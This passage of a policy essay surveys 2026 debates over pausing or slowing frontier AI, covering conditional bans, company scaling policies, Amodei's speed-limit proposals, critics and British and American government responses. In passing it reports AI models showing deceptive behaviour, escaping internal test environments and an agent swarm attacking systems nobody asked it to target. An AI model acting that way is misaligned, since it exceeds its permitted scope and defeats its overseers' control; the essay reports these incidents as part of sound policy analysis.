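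Scholefield and colleagues give no separate rule for restarting. They want the institutes to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, so a developer could presumably resume once it had convinced them. However, the trigger is unclear when the institutes can neither show that a model is dangerous nor satisfy themselves that it is safe. The recommendations could be read as either allowing development to continue in that case or requiring it to stop. Current tests are so uncertain that this could happen with many models.

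The halt is also narrower than its name suggests. The Existential Risk Observatory, which proposed it, summarises it as a plan "to pause AI" when the institutes find the risks unacceptable. The recommended text would stop only the model in question, which is closer to a power over single models than to a general ban. A rival could continue with a similar model until the institutes found its risks unacceptable too.

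The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of 2025 is the broadest appeal for an agreement of this kind. It urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI that build on existing frameworks and companies' own commitments, and to have them operating and strongly enforced by the end of 2026. The call names dangers, including engineered pandemics and large-scale manipulation, but leaves governments to decide where the lines go, which is the hardest part of the negotiation. Leaving that open probably made the call easier to support.

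The deadline is less than a month away, and governments look almost certain to miss it. In July 2026 the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were still asking for help to build a mechanism that could slow development. In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was still setting out principles for national legislation. Neither would have been needed if states had already agreed on enforceable limits.

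### An expert panel and a one-month pause

In another design, the United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month once AI begins to speed up technological progress dramatically, which is sometimes called an intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide whether this had begun, guided by technical benchmarks, figures on AI investment and economic indicators. No single measurement would be decisive.

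During the month-long pause, the United States would hold a convention to draft treaties on further AI development and on other urgent problems, such as new weapons and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. Development would restart after the month unless the convention extended the pause. Of the four designs, this is the only one in which work resumes by default, whether or not anyone has made AI safer.

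The panel would have to act before AI posed a serious risk of taking control and before any country had an overwhelming lead, but late enough that political leaders could see the change coming and use AI to help negotiate. A formal announcement would give politicians a specific event to respond to in an otherwise gradual process. The plan works best if the acceleration takes months or a few years. If it took days, the convention would meet too late, and if it took decades, ordinary politics could cope. The leading country also needs to be more than a month ahead, or it could lose first place by pausing.

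Anthropic's experience suggests that the panel's task would be hard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a similar threshold, which a model crosses if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Progress at double the earlier rate also counts, if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration seems likely. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it is much faster than it would be without AI tools. METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled comes close to the threshold, although it covers only well-specified tasks. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the threshold had already been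 crossed.

### What companies promise about stopping

Anthropic has changed its promise the most. Its first policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in a February 2026 rewrite that Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the policy's most significant update yet.

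In the current policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which concern models that cross the threshold for automated research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
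- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, though it would "strongly consider" doing so. The pressure to continue would be greatest in that situation. The company can still stop for other reasons and has recently done so. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei could extend the current delay if safety and security have not improved enough by January.

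OpenAI has kept a stopping rule for longer. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it could deploy only models it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing only those rated "high" or lower. The 2025 version kept the halt on development at the "Critical" level.

That rule faced its first serious test in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this evidence and a separate security incident as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest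 planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported. On the same day, the company said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

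OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The framework had some effect, since a warning led to a pause. But OpenAI judged its own safeguards, chose when to resume, and began to change the rule just as it started to matter.

Google DeepMind's policy was more flexible from the start. Its 2024 framework allowed the company to pause development or "implement additional protocols" if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready.

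### Three objections

The record since 2023 supports the objection that companies move a threshold when they reach it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, it withdrew its promise to pause. People can also relax their standards without changing the written threshold. For example, a trigger drafted in 2020 might well have included deceptive behaviour by an AI. Current models have since shown such behaviour, but this has not led to a general halt.

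Some of the changes have good explanations. In 2024 Anthropic decided that an early version of its threshold for models that copy themselves had been too low to justify stronger safeguards. After finishing one round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because rushed testing gave worse results. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards then in favour could look ill-conceived after another year or two, and called the work "experimenting and prototyping". But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company changed its policy because it learned something or because it was no longer willing to follow through.

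Supporters of a legal trigger can reply that a company may rewrite its own policy at any time, whereas a law or treaty is harder to change. But governments would have to revise their thresholds too. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to review compute limits at least once a year, or even every couple of months, to keep up with algorithmic progress. A law could let officials tighten a limit quickly but require a legislative vote to loosen it.

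Another objection is that one company will not stop alone. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive defended the February rewrite by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky had foreseen this problem and suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause that applied if a developer outside the system was close to building a more capable model. Such a clause makes it easier for companies to commit, but it also allows one reckless company to release all the others from their commitments.

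The usual reply is to bind every company at once, through a shared auditor or a law, but this doesn't solve the problem between countries. Alaga and Schuett doubted in 2023 that a pause would let China catch up. They argued that it would be short, that export controls would restrict China's access to chips, and that Chinese companies had less reason to build frontier models. The last point is less convincing now, since MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind. A one-month pause would fit within that lead, but a halt lasting until alignment researchers succeed probably would not. A halt longer than the lead therefore needs China's agreement, and leading states dislike giving up an advantage. A reader's comment on the Existential Risk Observatory summary compares this to getting large polluters to accept meaningful limits on carbon.

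Supporters of an immediate ban also fear that developers could treat a trigger as permission to build everything below it, and race towards it hoping to stop in time. Alaga and Schuett accept that a pause might come too late if the model that failed its tests was already too dangerous to contain. Testing can also be risky, because evaluators may have to provoke the dangerous behaviour they are testing for.

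One answer is that developers are already allowed to build such models, so a trigger permits nothing new. This is right as long as an immediate ban cannot be passed. It would be wrong if politicians could pass an immediate ban but settled for a trigger instead, though the poor prospects of the current bills suggest that they do not yet have that choice.

A better answer is to set the trigger well before the danger. Anthropic tried this in its first policy, which called for a sixfold safety margin in training scale between the models it tested and the dangerous level. It dropped the fixed margin in 2024 because the science of testing did not allow confident predictions of how large the margin should be. Without such predictions, a cautious government would have to set the trigger far below the ability it fears. It would then stop more harmless models and lose much of the support that made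 a conditional ban attractive.

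## The case for blocking and slowing particular models

A government that prepares a ban in advance has to decide how close the whole field may come to the danger. It can avoid that decision by judging models one at a time, stopping those that look too dangerous and letting the rest go ahead. But even acceptable models could arrive too quickly for anyone to check properly, so supporters of this approach also want to limit how fast the field moves.

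Both measures help with timing. If the law already lets an agency block a model, the delay between evidence and action (*L*) shrinks to the length of one administrative decision. A speed limit pushes back the date when somebody has a dangerous model (*D*), which leaves more time for evidence to arrive.

The best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He published three essays on the subject in 2026, and in each he asked for stricter rules than in the one before.

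### Amodei's three proposals

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Until then, Amodei had mainly supported laws that make companies disclose their safety procedures and test results. He thought detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 might well have missed the real risks. Anthropic had seen this in its own safety policy, where requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance work. By June he considered the risks "clearly here", above all because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

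Under the June plan, an outside body would test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release only on one of these grounds and with protections against political favouritism. A framework of the same name, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, limits the rules to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work at the same level of compute, whereas Anthropic's framework would require tests.

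Amodei wrote in June that governments might need stronger measures "perhaps relatively soon", but that they should not go further than the evidence supported. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for stronger measures himself, asking companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that progress had accelerated sharply since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

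The September plan starts with *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

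In November, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
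5. The law paces the frontier as a whole.

The new plan would let the government block training and internal use as well as release, if any of these posed an unacceptable risk to the public. This closes a large gap in the June plan, which would have let a company train a dangerous model and run it in-house. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports giving the government this power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and would prefer a much greater slowdown.

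*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic. Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator could not block a release, so a bad assessment would stop a model only if the company or some other authority acted on it. Amodei's embedded evaluators would not make the final decision either, but the government would have the power to stop the company they reported on.

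### Why slow down now, and why not stop

Amodei objects to the pause that others proposed in 2023 on the grounds that nobody had a good use for the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". Researchers can now examine plenty of real failures in current models. He believes that if a slowdown delayed critical capabilities by even a year or two, alignment researchers could use the time to reduce the risk greatly.

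This is a good reason to expect more from alignment research now than in 2023. It is a weaker reason for having rejected a pause then, because governments could have used the time to draft laws, register chips and set up inspections without needing capable models to study.

Amodei still opposes a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he thinks companies can build it safely. In his view, the probability of harm depends on how carefully developers train, test and control their models, and good choices could make it "very small". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

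Lifland disagrees mainly about how long safety would take. He thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

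The American lead over China may be less fragile than it looks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. This argument supports a slowdown of months better than one of years, because once Chinese developers had caught up, they would have little left to copy and would have to advance on their own, which an American law would not prevent.

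### The speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. He does not want to forbid companies from using AI to write code and filter data, as they have for years. To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. One problem for Casar's proposed bill against recursive self-improvement is deciding how much research AI may do. Under Amodei's proposal, lawmakers would only have to decide which models may do it.

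In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests a rule under which the developer files a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. The waiting period starts that day, and until it ends the developer may use that version only for safety testing. The rule applies once a version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Because that comparison point stays fixed until another model completes its wait, a developer could not escape the rule through a series of small improvements.

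Training could continue during the wait. If the law also stopped training, annawang argues, developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would accumulate until training resumed. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a model already causing damage.

The AI Futures Project used a computer model of an AI *takeoff*, a period in which AI speeds up its own development, to estimate how much such waits would delay certain milestones. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He calls the assumptions generous, because the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The results vary widely around these medians.

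Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest takeoff model and looked further ahead, to superintelligence. They found a delay about twice as long as a single wait, since the rule applies again to each new generation. The delay stays this short because researchers keep working with the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

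Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, and his argument for slowing down depends on it. These results imply that his speed limit, with the initial wait he suggests, would gain only about a third of a year. The agency could lengthen the wait, and his plan also includes the power to block models outright.

### Anthropic's voluntary delay

Anthropic has begun to apply some of this to itself. It postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the models' alignment and the protection of their weights. Amodei said that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to research better ones. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter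 wait to competition and pressure from investors.

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the announcement came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. The company's policy requires a delay at that threshold only in certain competitive situations, and Amodei presents the new measures as voluntary.

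He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, however, postponing the pretraining run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The forecasters estimated this figure by delaying the pretraining run in their model while the rest of research and development went on. Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments, find better algorithms and improve existing models through post-training, so most of the work that leads to dangerous capabilities continues. The figure implies that a company would have to postpone pretraining by 14 to 21 days to delay the danger by one day. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It also depends on how much AI progress the forecasters' model attributes to pretraining, whose share has been falling as developers rely more on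 other methods.

By the same model, the 14-day wait matters more. If it stayed in force throughout the takeoff, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Amodei and the forecasters are measuring different things. Six weeks can be a large commercial sacrifice for one company but hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic also used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If that work prevents a theft of model weights, it reduces the danger without delaying any capability.

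Safety research might also grow without much of a slowdown. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to early safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting probability. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research does at most one percentage point better. However, the starting probabilities are assumptions, and the model caps how long any capability may be delayed, so it compares ways of allocating compute to safety research within a modest slowdown and does not test a halt of many years.

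### Critics who want more than a slowdown

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, criticizes the strategy behind the proposals. Amodei wants a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract staff and customers and so push other companies to copy them. For instance, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Mowshowitz likes the idea but replies that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race to superintelligence. He considers even the best current standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that leading the field accelerates it and that a company can set an example from second place, but he thinks the leader has more influence.

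The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares the wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) gives a more detailed argument against judging models one by one. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Westover argues that even if a perfect device could tell whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm, a government would be wrong to rely on it alone. A company might rightly refuse to deploy a model, but someone could still steal it or obtain the methods for making it. Promising to stop later also gives other countries less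 reason for trust than stopping now, and may leave too little time to negotiate.

Westover says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement under strong pressure to approve, and dangerous work could continue with official approval. As a stopgap, he prefers rules that don't require judging individual models. Such rules might bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or require them to cut the compute they use for that research to 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero.

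Such rules are harder to manipulate, but they also slow harmless work. Amodei's plan partly answers the criticism by including one, a waiting period that applies to a more capable model whether or not anyone has found it dangerous. The main disagreement is over how long the wait should be and whether the power to block individual models can be relied on to address the remaining risks.

### Who should decide

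Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, objects to who is making the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them when they become inconvenient. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think an earlier Anthropic proposal for a global mechanism to slow AI was "a genuine call to slow down".

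Karpf's best point is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Pay is another problem. If Anthropic or its backers paid the evaluators as much as its own engineers, the evaluators would depend on the company they were checking. If they earned much less, many would eventually apply for a job there. Karpf thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud its auditor failed to stop.

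Karpf wrote this in September, when the evaluators were a voluntary measure. The November plan would make them compulsory and back them with a government power, which answers his objection about legal force. The plan leaves open who pays the evaluators and how they stay independent, which a law would have to settle. One option is a public fund that charges every frontier company a fee and assigns the evaluators.

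### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry shapes its regulation to serve its own interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House official responsible for AI, objected to the companies' September proposals on similar grounds, telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves and ask for nothing in return. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he accused them of seeking to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic also has an economic motive, because it needs to keep its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast.

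The details of Amodei's plans partly support the charge. The June thresholds exempt small companies, and a rival that spends $1 billion on research can afford to have its models tested. The waiting period would probably hold back the leading company most, since it applies to models with significantly greater capabilities. But a common speed limit would also protect all the established companies from one another, so they have an obvious interest in helping to write it.

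Sacks is right to be wary of competitors who agree to hold back a product. That is a reason for Congress to set the limit and for a public agency to enforce it, so that the companies need no private agreement. His own suggestion, that the leading companies agree not to build superintelligence, is closer to the cartel he warns about than a legal limit would be.

The November plan answers him directly on liability. Amodei would leave the existing rules in place, so a company that obeyed the new law could still be sued for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Amodei and Mowshowitz both say lawsuits alone are not enough. Courts normally award damages after the harm, and Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that could not pay such a sum would have less reason to prevent the loss than the people who would bear it.

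## The case against prohibiting development

Opponents of a ban give different reasons for keeping development lawful. Sacks complains that established companies would use safety rules to protect themselves. Other opponents expect AI to do harm but think people can handle it as they have handled the harms of earlier technologies. Some doubt that anyone has shown a catastrophe to be likely, and others stress what people would lose by waiting. The British government mainly argues that one country acting alone could not make a ban work.

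### Regulating uses

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the most developed version of the first argument. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal, but over decades. A better model has little effect until somebody builds products with it and organisations change how they work. In fields such as medicine, regulators and professionals must also accept the results. This takes time, and early failures show people what to correct. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the evidence (*E*) will arrive well before the worst danger (*D*), and governments lose little by waiting for the evidence.

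Narayanan and Kapoor also think developers are badly placed to prevent misuse. A developer cannot tell whether a marketer or a fraudster will send the persuasive email its model writes, but email providers and banks see more of the context and can block the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to strengthen defences like these, an approach they call *resilience*, in contrast to *nonproliferation*, which limits who may have the technology. In their view, nonproliferation gets harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper. They also think it concentrates power in the few organisations allowed to build AI and leaves everyone else unprepared if a dangerous model gets out.

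A country that gave up new models while others kept building them would weaken its own defences, because defenders need models about as good as attackers'. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the British minister for AI reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments (Narayan, 2026).

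Regulating by harm still allows some bans. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025) records Narayan telling MPs about a new offence that criminalises AI models optimised for child sexual abuse. The offence applies to the model itself, regardless of how anyone has used it. But such a model's only purpose is already a serious crime, whereas a general frontier model has thousands of lawful purposes.

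The escapes from internal test environments in 2026 are the main difficulty for this argument. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has disclosed four of them and Meta has disclosed a similar incident. The companies were only testing the models, so a law about uses would not have applied. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected much of AI safety to come from ordinary engineering controls, such as giving a system access only to what it needs, but in these cases the companies' controls failed.

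Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a company whose agents escape from a test has a security problem, which the law can address through containment rules and liability, just as governments did not ban chemistry when factories leaked. That is a reasonable answer to incidents of this size, but it gives up part of their original position, because rules on containment are rules on development.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are far more alarming. Both groups agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic measures therefore depends partly on a forecast that such systems are not close. METR's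 estimate that AI has helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic counts against that forecast, although faster progress inside a laboratory does not mean that hospitals or law firms will change faster.

### Predictions of catastrophe

Governments can usually support a ban on a medicine or pesticide with trial data or toxicology, but nobody has comparable data on superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that forecasters can justify a probability in only a few ways. They can count similar past events, as insurers do, but no technology has ever caused human extinction. They can calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave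 a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, gave 0.38%.

On this view, the 10% chance that MIRI's researchers consider sufficient for a global halt is only an opinion, and a weak basis for sending people to prison. People also still disagree about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it, as a speaker noted in a House of Lords exchange in January 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

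The best reply to sceptics of risk estimates is that if nobody can calculate the risk, nobody can show that it is small. The sceptics answer that this reasoning would justify banning anything for which someone can imagine a terrible outcome. More forecasts would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when evidence is lacking. The sceptics' argument is stronger against a permanent ban with criminal penalties than against a pause of a few months, because a mistaken pause would do much less harm.

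Events have weakened part of the sceptical case. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, notes that two OpenAI systems broke the hardest hacking test of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in five hours. That result and the escapes from test environments provide observed evidence for two premises of the catastrophe argument: that models can acquire dangerous abilities, and that they sometimes act against their developers' wishes. The inference from these premises to human extinction is still theoretical.

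### The cost of delay

About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that better science might treat. If advanced AI would bring a cure forward by five years, a five-year halt would lead to the deaths of people whom the earlier cure would have saved. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can name the victims, but they matter just as much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has included them in a formal model of when to develop superintelligence.

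Prohibition would also mean losing economic gains. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. At the upper end, the economy would be up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

But these estimates are for AI as a whole, and a halt like MIRI's would not give up all of that growth, because it spares existing models and narrow systems. It would give up the extra benefit of models that do not exist yet, which is much harder to estimate. The committee thinks businesses and the public will adopt AI widely only if they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust, so weak safety rules could themselves delay the benefits.

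This argument has nevertheless become stronger over the past year. When chatbots mainly summarised documents, it was hard to see how the next model might lead to a new medicine. Astra's near-perfect score on unpublished physics calculations makes that link more plausible, since a model that can do an expert's calculations may speed up other sciences too. Longer delays also mean losing more of these benefits, so the argument is a serious objection to a halt of several decades but a fairly minor one to a delay of six weeks.

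### Britain's refusal to act alone

If one country bans a line of research, the researchers can move and customers can buy the results from abroad. The country loses influence over the technology, and its people are no safer, because a dangerous model built elsewhere threatens them just as much.

The British government has relied on this argument more than any other. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach.

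Narayan, a British minister, told an audience at the Labour Party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer who trains on unlicensed material, but the law does not forbid the training.

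In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law regulating frontier AI, Constantin reports. Reynolds also said that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that having rules with nobody to regulate would be as bad as having all the players and no rules. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

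The two ministers' reasons don't fit together well. If nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, the country would lose almost nothing by banning its development there, but the ban would also achieve little. Reynolds's concern applies mainly to the other half of Sobel's bill, the ban on deployment and operation, which would affect foreign companies that sell to British customers. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Whether it can do so without losing access to foreign AI depends on how much American companies want British customers, which nobody has tested.

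Campaigners say the government is answering a proposal they have not made. "No serious advocate is calling for Britain to shut down its AI industry unilaterally," said Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, part of a movement that campaigns for a halt. The letter to Burnham likewise asked him to seek an international agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. This is a good reply to the government, but Sobel's bill would still apply only to Britain. The argument against a ban in one country is much weaker in the United States, where a ban would directly cover most of the leading developers and the main obstacle is rivalry with China.

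By late November Burnham himself was describing the danger in terms close to the campaigners'. In the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), he warned that AI which improves itself without human control would be "a dangerous tipping point". He called for urgent international agreement on four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
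- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these is a ban, but the first, if strictly enforced, would exclude any system that people could not reliably control, which is close to the demand in the October 2025 statement. Doubt about the danger is therefore no longer Britain's main reason for opposing prohibition. Britain prefers a common international standard to a law of its own, but currently has neither.

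### The proposed "kill switch"

The government also turned down a measure that would not have restricted development. *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill proposed "last-resort powers" that would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an emergency. According to Computer Weekly, operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises. After an incident, they could resume only once they had acted to reduce the risk and started monitoring for further incidents. They would get as much notice as possible of a shutdown order and could challenge it. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net".

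On 11 September the Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*). This is partly right, since a British minister could not shut down a model running in Texas, and shutting down a data centre would also cut off any hospital or bank that depended on it. But the proposed kill switch was for emergencies in which leaving the system on would be worse. It is also the kind of defence that Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience approach calls for, so someone who opposes a ban on development for their reasons could well support it.

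In October Narayan announced that the government would instead plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. It would also extend the use of AI in its cyber defences and explore British hardware that could help verify claims about AI systems. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment of its own to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If Smith is right, the government was already seeking the kind of power that Reynolds later said no single country could create.

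### The White House accord

The American government cannot say that the developers are out of its reach, and it has chosen to rely on their promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino sets out its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
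2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

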